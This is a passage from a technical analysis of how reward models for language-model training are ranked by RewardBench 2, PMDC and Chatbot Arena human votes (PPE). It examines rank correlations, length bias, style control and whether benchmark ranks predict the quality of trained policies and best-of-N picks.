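With eight models, the squared rank differences add up to 108. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B accounts for 49 of that because it falls from first to eighth. Adding only that model to the original five would have lowered rho from 0.80 to 0.03.

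Counting reversed pairs shows where the change comes from. The last column of the next table counts only clear reversals, meaning reversed pairs at least 3 points apart on RewardBench 2 and at least 10 percentage points apart in agreement rate. These cut-offs are arbitrary, but they remove most near ties.

| Pairs of models | Number of pairs | Reversed | Clearly reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both older | 10 | 2 | 0 |
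| One older, one V2 | 15 | 13 | 8 |
| Both V2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 28 | 17 | 9 |

Fifteen of the 17 reversals, including all nine clear ones, involve a V2 model. Six of those nine involve Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The other two reversals are between older models, and each has a small margin in one of the two rankings. QRM leads the Skywork Gemma model by 0.9 points on RewardBench 2, and ArmoRM leads the original Skywork Llama model by 4.2 percentage points in PMDC.

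Most of the disagreement between the two rankings comes from the V2 models, which rank high on RewardBench 2 and low in PMDC. The two tests order the older models similarly, though this comparison covers only five models. An explanation of the reordering therefore has to explain why the V2 models fall. A general difference between static and disagreement-based tests would not be enough, because it should have reordered the older models too.

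Adding the DeBERTa model to the calculation moves rho from −0.29 to −0.10 and changes the sign of Pearson's r, from −0.16 to 0.13. The model scores 32.0 on RewardBench 2, not far above the 25% that random guessing would get in most domains and more than 34 points below the next lowest score. PMDC ranks it above two V2 models that score 74.7 and 84.1 on RewardBench 2, but still below average. This one point, low on both scales, is enough to tilt the fitted line upwards. Someone who reported only Pearson's r could therefore describe the relationship as weakly positive or weakly negative, depending on whether they included this obsolete model.

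The Mistral model's RewardBench 2 score is missing, so the model could take any of ten places in that ranking. Trying all ten gives a rho between −0.19 and 0.12. The correlation for PMDC's full set of ten models is therefore close to zero wherever the Mistral model ranks.

### What does an agreement rate of 24.9% mean?

PMDC's agreement rates are relative scores. A reader who mistakes them for accuracies could conclude that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is wrong three times out of four. Luo and colleagues encourage this misreading when they write that the rates complement the ranking by "measuring absolute reliability on contentious samples".

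A contested pair normally has one winner and one loser, so the ten rates average 49.9%. The average would be about 50% whether the ten reward models were excellent or poor.

That average alone doesn't prove that nearly every selected pair had one winner and one loser, since pairs on which both models were right could have balanced pairs on which both were wrong. The Bradley–Terry scores provide a second check, because such pairs count towards the agreement rates but not towards the scores. If there were many of them, the win rates implied by the scores would differ from the agreement rates. The top model leads QRM by 1.217 points, which implies an expected win rate of 77%, and the bottom model by 3.547 points, which implies 97%. Averaged over all nine opponents, its expected win rate is 91.6%, the same as its agreement rate. The expected win rate and agreement rate are 74.9% and 74.8% for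 QRM, both 49.9% for URM, and 25.1% and 24.9% for the bottom model. So almost all of the selected pairs must have had one winner and one loser.

Agreement rates and Bradley–Terry scores summarize the same wins and losses, so they would correlate just as strongly if the oracle had tossed a coin for each verdict. Their strong correlation therefore doesn't confirm that the framework is robust, as Luo and colleagues argue it does.

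A model's expected win rate also depends on which other models it is compared with. Without the Skywork Gemma model, QRM's expected win rate would rise from 75% to 81% and the bottom model's from 25% to 28%, though no verdict on either model would change. Against only the three models directly above it, the bottom model's expected win rate is 40%.

The verdicts also cover very little of the pool. With 90 verdicts per model, an agreement rate of 24.9% means about 68 disagreements with the oracle, which involve at most 0.7% of the 10,000 pairs. With 100 pairs per match, the largest number that Luo and colleagues tried, the share would be at most 6.8%. The model could agree with the oracle on every other pair, which would put its accuracy on the pool above 90%, or it could be wrong on most of them. The agreement rate doesn't show which is true, because the selection formula picked the pairs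 for being unusual.

The rates are absolute in a limited sense. The oracle rejected the bottom model's choice on three-quarters of the pairs selected for that model, and in most of these cases another available reward model preferred the answer that the oracle chose. This is useful evidence of specific failures. To measure reliability in the usual sense, a tester would have the oracle judge a random sample from the whole pool and count how often each reward model agreed with it. Luo and colleagues ran a version of their competition on randomly chosen pairs, but they report only the resulting ranks.

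### How certain is each position?

Luo and colleagues publish no margins of error for the scores or the agreement rates, and it is unclear how many verdicts the table is based on. With the default of 90 verdicts per model, every agreement rate would have to be a multiple of 1/90, but only one of the ten published rates is (36.7%, or 33 out of 90). All ten would fit 900 verdicts per model, which is what 100 pairs per match would produce. Luo and colleagues also retrained a reward model on the oracle's verdicts, using 4,500 pairs, which equals 45 matches of 100 pairs. The main table may come from this larger set.

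The number of verdicts per model matters for the middle of the ranking. If the verdicts were independent, a rate near 50% would have a standard error of 5.3 percentage points with 90 verdicts and 1.7 points with 900. URM, ArmoRM and the original Skywork Llama model, in places 4 to 6, have rates of 49.9, 48.3 and 44.1%. With 90 verdicts each, their order would be close to arbitrary. With 900, the Skywork model probably does belong below the other two, but URM and ArmoRM would still be tied. The gaps are just as small between places 7 and 8 (0.9 points) and between places 9 and 10 (1.1 points). It would be reasonable to say that two V2 models share last place.

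The true uncertainty is larger than these figures, however, because several verdicts can concern the same oddly scored answer and so are not independent. If a model's 90 verdicts came in groups of three, with the same result within each group, they would carry no more information than 30 independent verdicts, and the standard error would rise from 5.3 to 9.1 points.

The correlation is unstable because the samples are small. Rho for the five older models is 0.8, but it would rise to 0.9 if ArmoRM and the original Skywork Llama model swapped places in PMDC, or fall to 0.6 if ArmoRM and URM swapped instead. Both swaps are plausible with 90 verdicts per model.

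The eight-model result holds up better when close calls are reversed. If we reversed every close call where doing so would bring the two rankings nearer together, rho would rise from −0.29 to 0.14, still far below the 0.8 of the older models. A call counts as close if the gap is under 2 points on RewardBench 2 or under 5 percentage points in PMDC. The negative rho does not show that the two tests are opposed, because two unrelated rankings of eight models have a rho at least as far from zero as −0.29 about half the time.

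These ten models may not represent reward models in general. The sample is small, and its members are not independent, since Skywork built five of them. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the original RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had learned from very similar data. When related models move together in a ranking, they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. The three V2 models share a developer and a body of preference training data, so their fall is perhaps better counted as one observation than as three. A different set of ten reward models, with no V2 models or with six, could have produced a correlation almost anywhere between the values in the table above, or outside them.

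### Bootstrap intervals and the choice of a winner

A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a ranking from the data already collected. The analyst draws prompts at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new set is the same size, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then recalculates every model's score from the new set, records the ranking, and repeats the process perhaps a thousand times. A model's bootstrap interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of its recalculated ranks. If the interval runs from 4 to 6, the model's exact rank within that range is uncertain.

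For PMDC, the intervals should come from resampling whole prompts, each with all its verdicts. Resampling single verdicts would treat three verdicts on one strange answer as independent and make the intervals too narrow. For RewardBench 2, the resampling should be done separately within each of the six domains, since the final score weights them equally. Stanford AIMS Lab has released the item-level results needed for this calculation.

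The same procedure gives an interval for rho. In each round, the analyst redraws the prompts of both tests, ranks the models on each and calculates the correlation between the two rankings. This interval would cover the uncertainty that comes from the prompts but not from the choice of reward models, which can be checked simply by leaving out one model or one family at a time, as in the calculation without the V2 models. It also wouldn't account for a bias in the oracle, because every redrawn set contains the same oracle's verdicts. Luo and colleagues' five repeat runs go further than a bootstrap in one respect, since each run selected its pairs from new material.

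A correlation covers the whole ranking, but a team usually needs only one reward model, so it also matters whether the top model changes. Among the five older models it does, despite the high rho: QRM ranks first on RewardBench 2, and the Skywork Gemma model ranks first on PMDC. On RewardBench 2, the Skywork Gemma model scores only 0.9 points below QRM, which could easily be chance because each score has a standard error of roughly one point. On PMDC, QRM's agreement is 16.8 percentage points lower than the Skywork Gemma model's, a gap of about three standard errors even with 90 verdicts per model. Of these five, the Skywork Gemma model would therefore be a sensible choice under either test.

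With the V2 models included, no such compromise is available. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads RewardBench 2 by 5.9 points, and the Skywork Gemma model leads PMDC by 16.8 percentage points, so neither lead is likely to be due to sampling error. The Gemma model scores 8.3 points below the leader on RewardBench 2, and that leader ranks last on PMDC.

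## How do reward models rank when human votes are the yardstick?

Reward models can also be ranked by how well they match the preferences of ordinary users, instead of the makers' checks used in RewardBench 2 or the language model's verdicts used in PMDC. On the website Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), a user types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed language models and votes for the better one. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) turned these votes into a test called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

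### The votes

Frick and colleagues drew 50,000 of these contests, sampled so that each of 20 language models appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, then kept 16,038 pairs of answers. The votes come from 6,120 people writing in more than 121 languages, and just over half of the prompts are in English. All 20 language models had been trained with some form of RLHF, which the researchers expected to make their answers harder for reward models to judge. A second part of PPE tests whether reward models recognize correct answers, and a training experiment compares scores on both parts with the quality of policies trained using the reward models.

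In the human-preference part, the better answer is the one the voter chose. Nobody checks whether that answer is true, and each pair has only one vote. As with the older preference sets, people disagree enough that even an ideal reward model would score well below 100%. The highest accuracy in the overall table is 68.59%, from a group of prompted language models acting as judges, and the best reward model reaches 66.56%.

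The test is also dated. Its votes are from 2024, and its language models include GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which newer systems have since overtaken.

### Ranking answers and ranking language models

Analysts can use human votes to test a reward model in two ways. The first is to measure its accuracy, which is how often it picks the same answer as the voter, excluding contests that voters called a tie. The second is to check whether it ranks the 20 language models in the same order as the voters do. For this, the analyst has the reward model judge every contest, ranks the language models by the results, and compares that ranking with the one from the human votes.

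Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau directly compare the reward model's ranking of language models with the voters' ranking. Row-wise Pearson correlation uses more detail, comparing each language model's win rates against each opponent under the reward model with its win rates under the votes. Confidence agreement considers only pairs of language models that the votes clearly separate. A reward model gains a point if it clearly separates such a pair in the same order, loses one if it clearly reverses the order, and gets nothing if it can't separate the two.

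The table lists every reward model in the overall results, by accuracy. The length baseline is a rule that always picks the longer answer.

| | Accuracy | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Row-wise Pearson | Confidence agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.56% | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.59% | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.92% | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
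| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.37% | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.05% | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.02% | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.00% | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.57% | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| *Length baseline* | 59.81% | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.28% | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
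| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.12% | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Starling-RM-7B-Alpha | 58.93% | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 57.22% | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.62% | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

Athene-RM-70B ranks first on accuracy, and several of the people who made PPE also helped build the model. Many of the gaps between lower-ranked models are small. Each accuracy has a standard error of at least 0.4 points, so the three models between 62.0% and 62.4% are effectively tied.

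Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranks last of the 13 reward models by accuracy but first by Spearman correlation, at 95.49 on the paper's scale of 100. Its Kendall's tau of 0.84 means that it orders only 15 of the 190 possible pairs of language models differently from the human votes.

The reward model rankings by accuracy and by Spearman correlation have a rank correlation of 0.36, which rises to 0.73 without the Skywork Gemma model. Other models also change rank considerably. ArmoRM is eighth by accuracy and fourth by Spearman correlation, while Eurus-RM-7B is sixth and eleventh. Frick, Li and colleagues suggest in their post about the benchmark, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, that accuracy may suit tasks that rank individual answers, such as training, and that Spearman correlation may suit tasks that rank language models, such as evaluation.

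### Why noise can leave the order intact

Suppose voters compare two language models, P and Q, 1,000 times and choose P's answer in 600 cases. A noisy reward model matches the voter's choice 57% of the time, and its errors are random and don't depend on which language model wrote which answer. A biased reward model scores long answers higher, and Q tends to write long answers. The biased model matches all 400 votes for Q but only 250 of the 600 votes for P.

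| | Agreement with voters | P chosen | Q chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | | 600 | 400 |
| Noisy reward model (expected) | 57% | 514 | 486 |
| Biased reward model | 65% | 250 | 750 |

The biased model is more accurate but wrongly ranks Q above P. The noisy model's errors hurt both language models in proportion to their wins, so they shrink P's lead without reversing it. With 1,000 votes, the noisy model would put Q first by chance about one time in five. With 10,000 votes, it would almost never do so, but the biased model would be even more likely to rank Q first.

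The real data show the same contrast. Nemotron-4-340B and the length baseline are half a point apart in accuracy, but Nemotron orders the language models with a rho of 0.86 and the length baseline with 0.34. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) describes a related problem with language models that judge marketing ideas. Different judges favoured particular language models, so changing the judge often changed the ranking. The judges' rank correlation with human panels was typically 0.35 or less.

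Random noise alone probably can't explain the Skywork Gemma model's result, though. Each language model appears in about 1,600 PPE contests. If a reward model copied the votes with random errors and matched them 56.62% of the time, the differences between win rates would shrink to 13% of their original size (2 × 0.5662 − 1). Win rates that ran from 30 to 70% among voters would run from about 47 to 53%, each with a standard error of more than one percentage point. A simple calculation for 20 language models with evenly spaced win rates gives a rho of around 0.8 instead of 0.95.

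Noise in the votes is also part of the explanation. In the example above, a reward model that always chose P would rank the two language models correctly, even though it would agree with only 60% of the votes. Its choices would reflect which language model is better on average, but not what a particular voter liked in a particular answer. The Skywork Gemma model may be more like this reward model than like a noisy copy of the votes.

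Its noise does show when there are fewer votes. On PPE's 2,564 mathematics prompts, its rho falls to 0.76 and it clearly separates only 25% of language model pairs, fewer than any other reward model in the test.

### A possible software fault

Some of that noise may not come from the reward model itself. Liu and colleagues later ran many of the same reward models on the PPE votes. Of the nine that appear in both tables, seven have accuracies within 0.3 points of the original figures. Eurus-RM-7B scores 2.4 points lower in the rerun, and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 3.7 points higher (60.3% instead of 56.62%). The Skywork model's average on PPE's correctness tests rises by a similar amount. Liu and colleagues belong to the team that built that model, so they had an interest in a good result but were also likely to know how to run it properly.

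Skywork warns on the model's download page that a default software setting may cause bugs that "significantly degrade the model's performance". The setting selects the routine that computes attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words in a text to one another. The available routines should give nearly identical results.

In *Interpretation of scores*, a discussion on the same hosting site, a user reported that one answer scored −21.1 without the recommended routine and 1.07 with it. The user wasn't sure whether the routine or reduced numerical precision caused the change. The same answer scored higher than the alternative both times, so a large change in score doesn't necessarily change accuracy.

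Such faults are easy to miss because the program still returns a number. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes one in which the software cut off the end of the text, including the marker where a reward model should produce its score.

A software fault could produce the odd combination in the PPE table. If the software effectively chose at random on 36% of the pairs, an accuracy of 60.3% would fall to 56.6%, but the order of the language models would stay mostly the same. This is only a conjecture about the original run. Liu and colleagues' table gives accuracy but no rank correlation, so we also can't tell from it whether the rho of 0.95 would hold up.

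With the higher accuracy, the Skywork Gemma model would rank ninth of the 13 instead of last, so the sharpest contrast in the table may be partly an artefact. But the two kinds of ranking differ even without this model, as the comparison between Nemotron and the length baseline shows.

### How far does length alone go?

Always choosing the longer answer gives an accuracy of 59.81%, higher than five of the 13 trained reward models. It follows that voters chose the longer answer about 60% of the time. When Frick and colleagues looked only at votes where the shorter answer won, the length baseline's accuracy dropped to 6.10%. (It should be zero, so the baseline and the subset probably measure length in slightly different ways.)

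The trained reward models differ widely on the same subset. The last column below estimates how often each one picks the longer answer, assuming the subset contains every vote for a shorter answer and those votes make up 40% of the total.

| | Accuracy, all votes | Accuracy, shorter answer won | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.92% | 39.23% | about 72% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.56% | 55.81% | about 62% |
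| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.62% | 54.50% | about 53% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.28% | 62.65% | about 49% |

Starling-RM-34B chose the longer answer in an estimated 71 or 72 out of 100 votes. The shorter answer won 40 of the 100, and the model got 39% of those right, or about 16, so it wrongly chose the longer answer in the other 24. It got 63 right in total, so it must have been right on 47 of the 60 votes that the longer answer won. These estimates could be off by several points, but the differences between the models are larger than that.

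Starling-RM-34B favors longer answers more strongly than the voters do, and Athene-RM-70B favors them about as much. Length hardly affects Nemotron's scores. Nemotron is the most accurate model on votes where the shorter answer won, but on the full set of votes it scores half a point below a rule that ignores the answers' content. Ranking reward models by raw accuracy therefore favors models that share the voters' preference for longer answers.

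A longer answer may explain more or cover a case that the shorter one leaves out, so we can't conclude that the voters were mistaken 60% of the time, or even that they are biased. The votes alone don't show how much of the preference is for length and how much is for what the extra words contain. The subset where the shorter answer won isn't a fair test by itself either, because a reward model that always picked the shorter answer would score close to 100% on it.

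### Style control

Style control is an attempt to separate a language model's quality from the look of its answers. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences between the answers themselves:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B + b₁ × length difference + b₂ × formatting difference))]

R_A and R_B are the ratings of the two language models. The weights b₁ and b₂ measure how much voters respond to length and to formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. In practice, each kind of formatting can have its own weight. A fitting program estimates the ratings and weights together. It can tell the ratings from the weights because the same language models meet on many prompts, and A's answer is much longer than B's on some and shorter on others. If A tends to win when its answer is longer, the length weight accounts for part of A's success.

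Suppose A wins 60% of its contests with B, a lead of 0.41 on the Bradley–Terry scale. If A usually writes longer answers, and the fit attributes 0.30 of that lead to length, A's lead after style control is 0.11. The fit then predicts that A would win about 53% of contests between answers of equal length.

The correction is reliable only if its assumptions hold. If A's answers are longer because they are more thorough, style control removes credit that A deserved. It also can't correct for a style feature that nobody measured, such as a flattering tone.

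Style control adjusts language models' ratings, not individual votes, so it doesn't change the accuracies in the PPE table. Frick and colleagues applied it to the ratings of the policies they trained. A tester can check a reward model for the same problem by comparing its accuracy on votes for shorter answers with its accuracy on votes for longer ones, as in the table above.

Style control remains in use. *RSI Arena* (2026), which has people vote on answers from competing language models, publishes ratings with and without it. The controlled ratings account for answer length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and for the number of formatting marks.

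### Newer reward models on the 2024 votes

Researchers still use the PPE votes to test new reward models. *Open Rubric System*, for example, used them as one of its four benchmarks. Liu and colleagues made the widest comparison, running their own V2 models and 24 older ones on both the PPE votes and RewardBench 2.

| | RewardBench 2 | Accuracy on PPE votes |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 77.3% |
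| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 70.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 61.3 | 65.3% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 64.2% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 45.5 | 62.8% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 52.3% |

Among the 24 older models, the rank correlation between RewardBench 2 and the human votes is only 0.15. QRM-Gemma-2-27B shares first place on RewardBench 2 but comes last on the votes, where it does little better than guessing. It has the same base model as the Skywork Gemma model, so a software fault is possible here too, though there is no direct evidence of one. Without QRM-Gemma-2-27B, the correlation is 0.30. All but three of the older models have accuracies between 59 and 65% on the votes, so small differences can move a model several places.

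By contrast, both tests rank the eight V2 models in exactly the same order. Even the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, beats all 24 older models on human votes. Athene-RM-70B would have beaten it but is not in the comparison. Adding the V2 models raises the correlation to 0.41. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which PMDC ranks last, beats the older models by a wide margin on human votes. An experimental version trained on more data reaches 79.8%.

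These are the developer's own figures, which are surprisingly high for a test with a single vote per pair. They exceed the best result in the original PPE table by about nine and eleven points. Liu and colleagues removed any training pair that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt, which should prevent the simplest kind of memorization. A reward model could still learn the tastes of Chatbot Arena's users from other votes, if the training data contain any. That would help a team that wants to please those users, but would be less useful to a team whose users have different tastes.

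### Newer votes

Frick and colleagues designed the test so that anyone with new votes could update it, and more recent votes are available. According to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), LMArena's latest public release has 135,634 votes on 53 language models, collected between April and July 2025. That is more than eight times as many votes as PPE has, and the models are from a later generation.

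*DualEval* (2026) used human votes on arena prompts to check two reward models, one public and one proprietary. Like PPE, it left out ties.

| Domain | Votes | Public reward model | Proprietary reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57.3% | 73.9% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 70.8% | 87.5% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 59.6% | 74.2% |

Weighted by number of votes, average accuracy is 62% for the public model, which is typical of the older reward models on PPE, and 75% for the proprietary one, which is close to the best V2 models. This is some independent evidence that votes are more predictable than the 2024 results suggested, although the two tests use different prompts and the samples here are small. The mathematics accuracies, for example, are based on 120 votes and have standard errors of three to four points. Both reward models did best in mathematics,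 perhaps because voters agree more when one answer is plainly wrong.

Collecting more votes reduces random error but doesn't change who is voting. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) notes that LMArena's voters are anonymous and that the release contains no demographic data, so they can only be grouped by the language of their prompts. It finds that preferences differ between these language groups. A reward model's rank on the pooled votes therefore depends on the mix of voters. A team whose users mostly write in one language would do better to calculate accuracy on votes in that language.

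## Does a reward model's rank predict how good a language model it trains?

The most direct way to test a reward model is to train a policy with it and measure how good the policy becomes. Few teams have the compute to do this for every candidate. Malik and colleagues can score an average 8-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench 2 in about eight minutes, while each of their PPO experiments ran for two days on 16 GPUs. A benchmark ranking can replace such training runs only if it predicts their results. The evidence so far suggests that rankings predict the results of best-of-N sampling fairly well and those of training much less reliably.

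### Nine reward models and nine policies

Frick and colleagues tested this by training the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with nine different reward models. They collected 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Chatbot Arena and the rest from two sets of exam questions. Llama generated 16 answers to each prompt, and every reward model scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, a reward model's top-scoring answer became the chosen answer in a preference pair, and the answer at a random rank became the rejected one. The random ranks were the same for all nine reward models. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's 8,000 pairs, so the resulting policies differed only in which reward model had picked the pairs.

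The nine policies ran on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, alongside three unmodified Llama models. Users cast 12,190 blind votes, or about 2,000 per model. The table shows the resulting Arena Scores. The last three columns rank the nine reward models by accuracy on PPE's human votes, by how well they reproduce the voters' ranking of 20 language models (Spearman's rho), and by accuracy on MATH, a set of math problems.

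| Policy | Arena Score | 95% interval | Vote accuracy rank | Spearman rank | MATH rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, unmodified* | 1228 | 1218–1238 | | | |
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 2 | 3 | 3= |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 6 | 4 | 3= |
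| *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unmodified* | 1178 | 1168–1187 | | | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 3 | 5 | 5= |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 5 | 7 | 5= |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| *Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unmodified* | 1152 | 1143–1162 | | | |

Arena Scores use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The Athene-RM-70B policy leads the untrained model by 38 points, so voters would prefer it about 55% of the time. This modest lead brings the policy within 12 points of a Llama model almost nine times its size.

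The intervals are so wide that two scores have to differ by about 13 points before chance in the voting becomes an unlikely explanation. By that standard, four reward models clearly improved Llama, but ArmoRM's gain of 11 points could be chance. The other four policies score below the untrained model, but the differences are small and within the margin of error, so training with those reward models apparently made no difference that voters noticed. All nine reward models were popular and performed well on RewardBench.

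The intervals don't account for random variation in training. Each reward model trained only one policy, and a different random seed might have given a somewhat different score.

### Which measures predicted the result?

Frick and colleagues report that accuracy was the best predictor among the measures based on human votes, and that Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau were almost unrelated to the outcome. Recalculating the rank correlations from the published tables gives the same result.

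| Measure of the reward model | Rank correlation with Arena Score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on MATH | 0.81 |
| Accuracy on human votes | 0.67 |
| Row-wise Pearson correlation with the votes | 0.54 |
| Average accuracy on five sets of checkable questions | 0.48 |
| Confidence agreement with the votes | 0.32 |
| Kendall's tau with the voters' ranking | 0.19 |
| Spearman's rho with the voters' ranking | 0.12 |

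Among the 23 pairs of policies that are more than 13 points apart, accuracy on human votes puts 18 in the right order, while Spearman's rho gets 11 right, about as many as random guessing would.

Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy predicts better because it is finer-grained. It is measured on individual preferences, which DPO also trains on. Random errors largely cancel out when a reward model ranks language models, but in a training set each error becomes a pair with the wrong label.

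The clearest example is the Skywork Gemma model, which has the highest Spearman's rho and the lowest accuracy, and whose policy is no better than untrained Llama. However, a software fault may have lowered this model's PPE scores. If the same fault affected its choice of training pairs, the policy would be a poor guide to how well the reward model works when it runs properly. Without this model, the correlation for Spearman's rho rises from 0.12 to 0.40 and the correlation for accuracy falls only to 0.62, so accuracy still has the higher correlation, but by a much smaller margin.

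The two Athene models, which rank first and second on both accuracy and Arena Score, affect the results even more. Without them, the correlation for accuracy drops from 0.67 to 0.29. Accuracy therefore predicted the two best reward models but only weakly predicted the order of the other seven. OffsetBias, for instance, ranks eighth on accuracy but trained the fourth-best policy.

Length doesn't seem to explain these results. The Nemotron model, which is the most accurate on votes where the shorter answer won, trained the lowest-rated policy. If voters had marked that policy down only for brevity or plain formatting, style control should have lifted it, but its adjusted score of 1170 still ties for last. Style control only narrows the gap between the best and worst of the nine policies from 44 points to 39.

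### Average scores and worst scores

A reward model's score in its weakest category may matter more than its average. Frick and colleagues scored reward models on six categories of prompts, including coding, mathematics and easy prompts, and put the scores on a common scale. They then summarized each model by its best category score, its worst, or a value in between. For nearly every measure, the correlation with Arena Score grew as the summary moved towards the worst category, peaking at 0.80 for accuracy.

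Their explanation is that a policy in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. That is plausible for PPO, where the policy keeps generating new answers during training. It fits this experiment less well, because Llama generated all its answers before training began and could not adapt them to the reward model's weaknesses. A simpler possibility is that a reward model that is weak in one category gives many wrong labels for prompts in that category.

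### Answers that a program can check

The second half of PPE uses questions with checkable answers instead of votes. It covers general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and instruction following, with 2,555 prompts and 32 answers to each. All 32 come from the same language model, so the reward model must distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones that may look very similar. Frick and colleagues removed most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct.

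The simplest score is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which a reward model scores the correct answer above the incorrect one. Athene-RM-70B has the highest average of the reward models, at 69%. Accuracy varies a lot between subjects. InternLM2-7B-Reward gets 73% in mathematics but only 44% in programming, which is worse than guessing, while OffsetBias gets 68% in mathematics and 74% in programming.

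PPE also measures how the quality of a reward model's pick changes as it chooses from more answers, up to all 32. With a perfect reward model, more answers can only help. On the programming questions, many reward models showed overoptimization even though no language model was being trained. Their picks got worse as the number of answers grew, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the reward model scores highly.

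Of the five subjects, Frick and colleagues found mathematics the most predictive of Arena Scores, and in the table above it is even more predictive than accuracy on human votes. This isn't enough to conclude that teams should choose reward models by their mathematics scores, because the paper's charts compare at least 74 combinations of measure and category with the same nine outcomes. Even if none of these had any real connection with the outcomes, we would expect about two to reach a rank correlation of 0.67 by chance.

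### What nine preselected models can show

The experiment is good evidence that the choice of reward model matters, since the results of training with well-regarded reward models ranged from clear improvement to none. It is weaker evidence about which measure to trust, because it covered only nine models. With a sample that small, a rank correlation of 0.67 is compatible with a true value between about 0 and 0.9, and a correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value between about −0.6 and 0.7.

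The way Frick and colleagues chose the models also affects the results, especially for RewardBench. They report a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and Arena Scores, but they picked reward models that already did well on RewardBench, so the RewardBench scores differed little. If a benchmark had a correlation of 0.7 with training results across all reward models, the correlation would be about 0.3 in a group whose benchmark scores spread only a third as widely. A sample of nine from that group would show a negative correlation roughly one time in five. The finding suggests that RewardBench can't rank the top models, but not that a higher score makes a reward model worse.

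PPE's votes had an advantage, however, because both they and the Arena Scores come from users of Chatbot Arena, and most of the training prompts come from the same pool of conversations as the votes. Accuracy on those votes might be a worse predictor of how well a policy serves other people or does on a factual test.

The training method also limits the conclusions. DPO as used here depends only on how a reward model orders the 16 answers, so two reward models with the same order but very different gaps between scores would train identical policies with DPO, but not with PPO. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply to one starting model and one algorithm.

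### Best-of-N sampling

Benchmarks have been best at predicting best-of-N results. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, to write 16 answers to each prompt from seven evaluations covering mathematics, programming, factual recall, reasoning, instruction following and general chat. Each reward model picked one answer per prompt, and its result was the average score of its picks.

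The Pearson correlation between these results and RewardBench 2 scores was 0.87. Of the six domains, Factuality scores predicted the results best. Focus and Ties scores predicted them less well, which isn't surprising, since none of the seven evaluations directly tests the skills those two domains measure.

The 113 reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Using Tulu also made it easier. Malik and colleagues tried stronger language models too, but those answered so many questions correctly that the 16 answers to a question often differed little in quality. The results on different evaluations then stopped agreeing with one another. A correlation of 0.87 may therefore be too optimistic for a team choosing among several good reward models for a strong language model.

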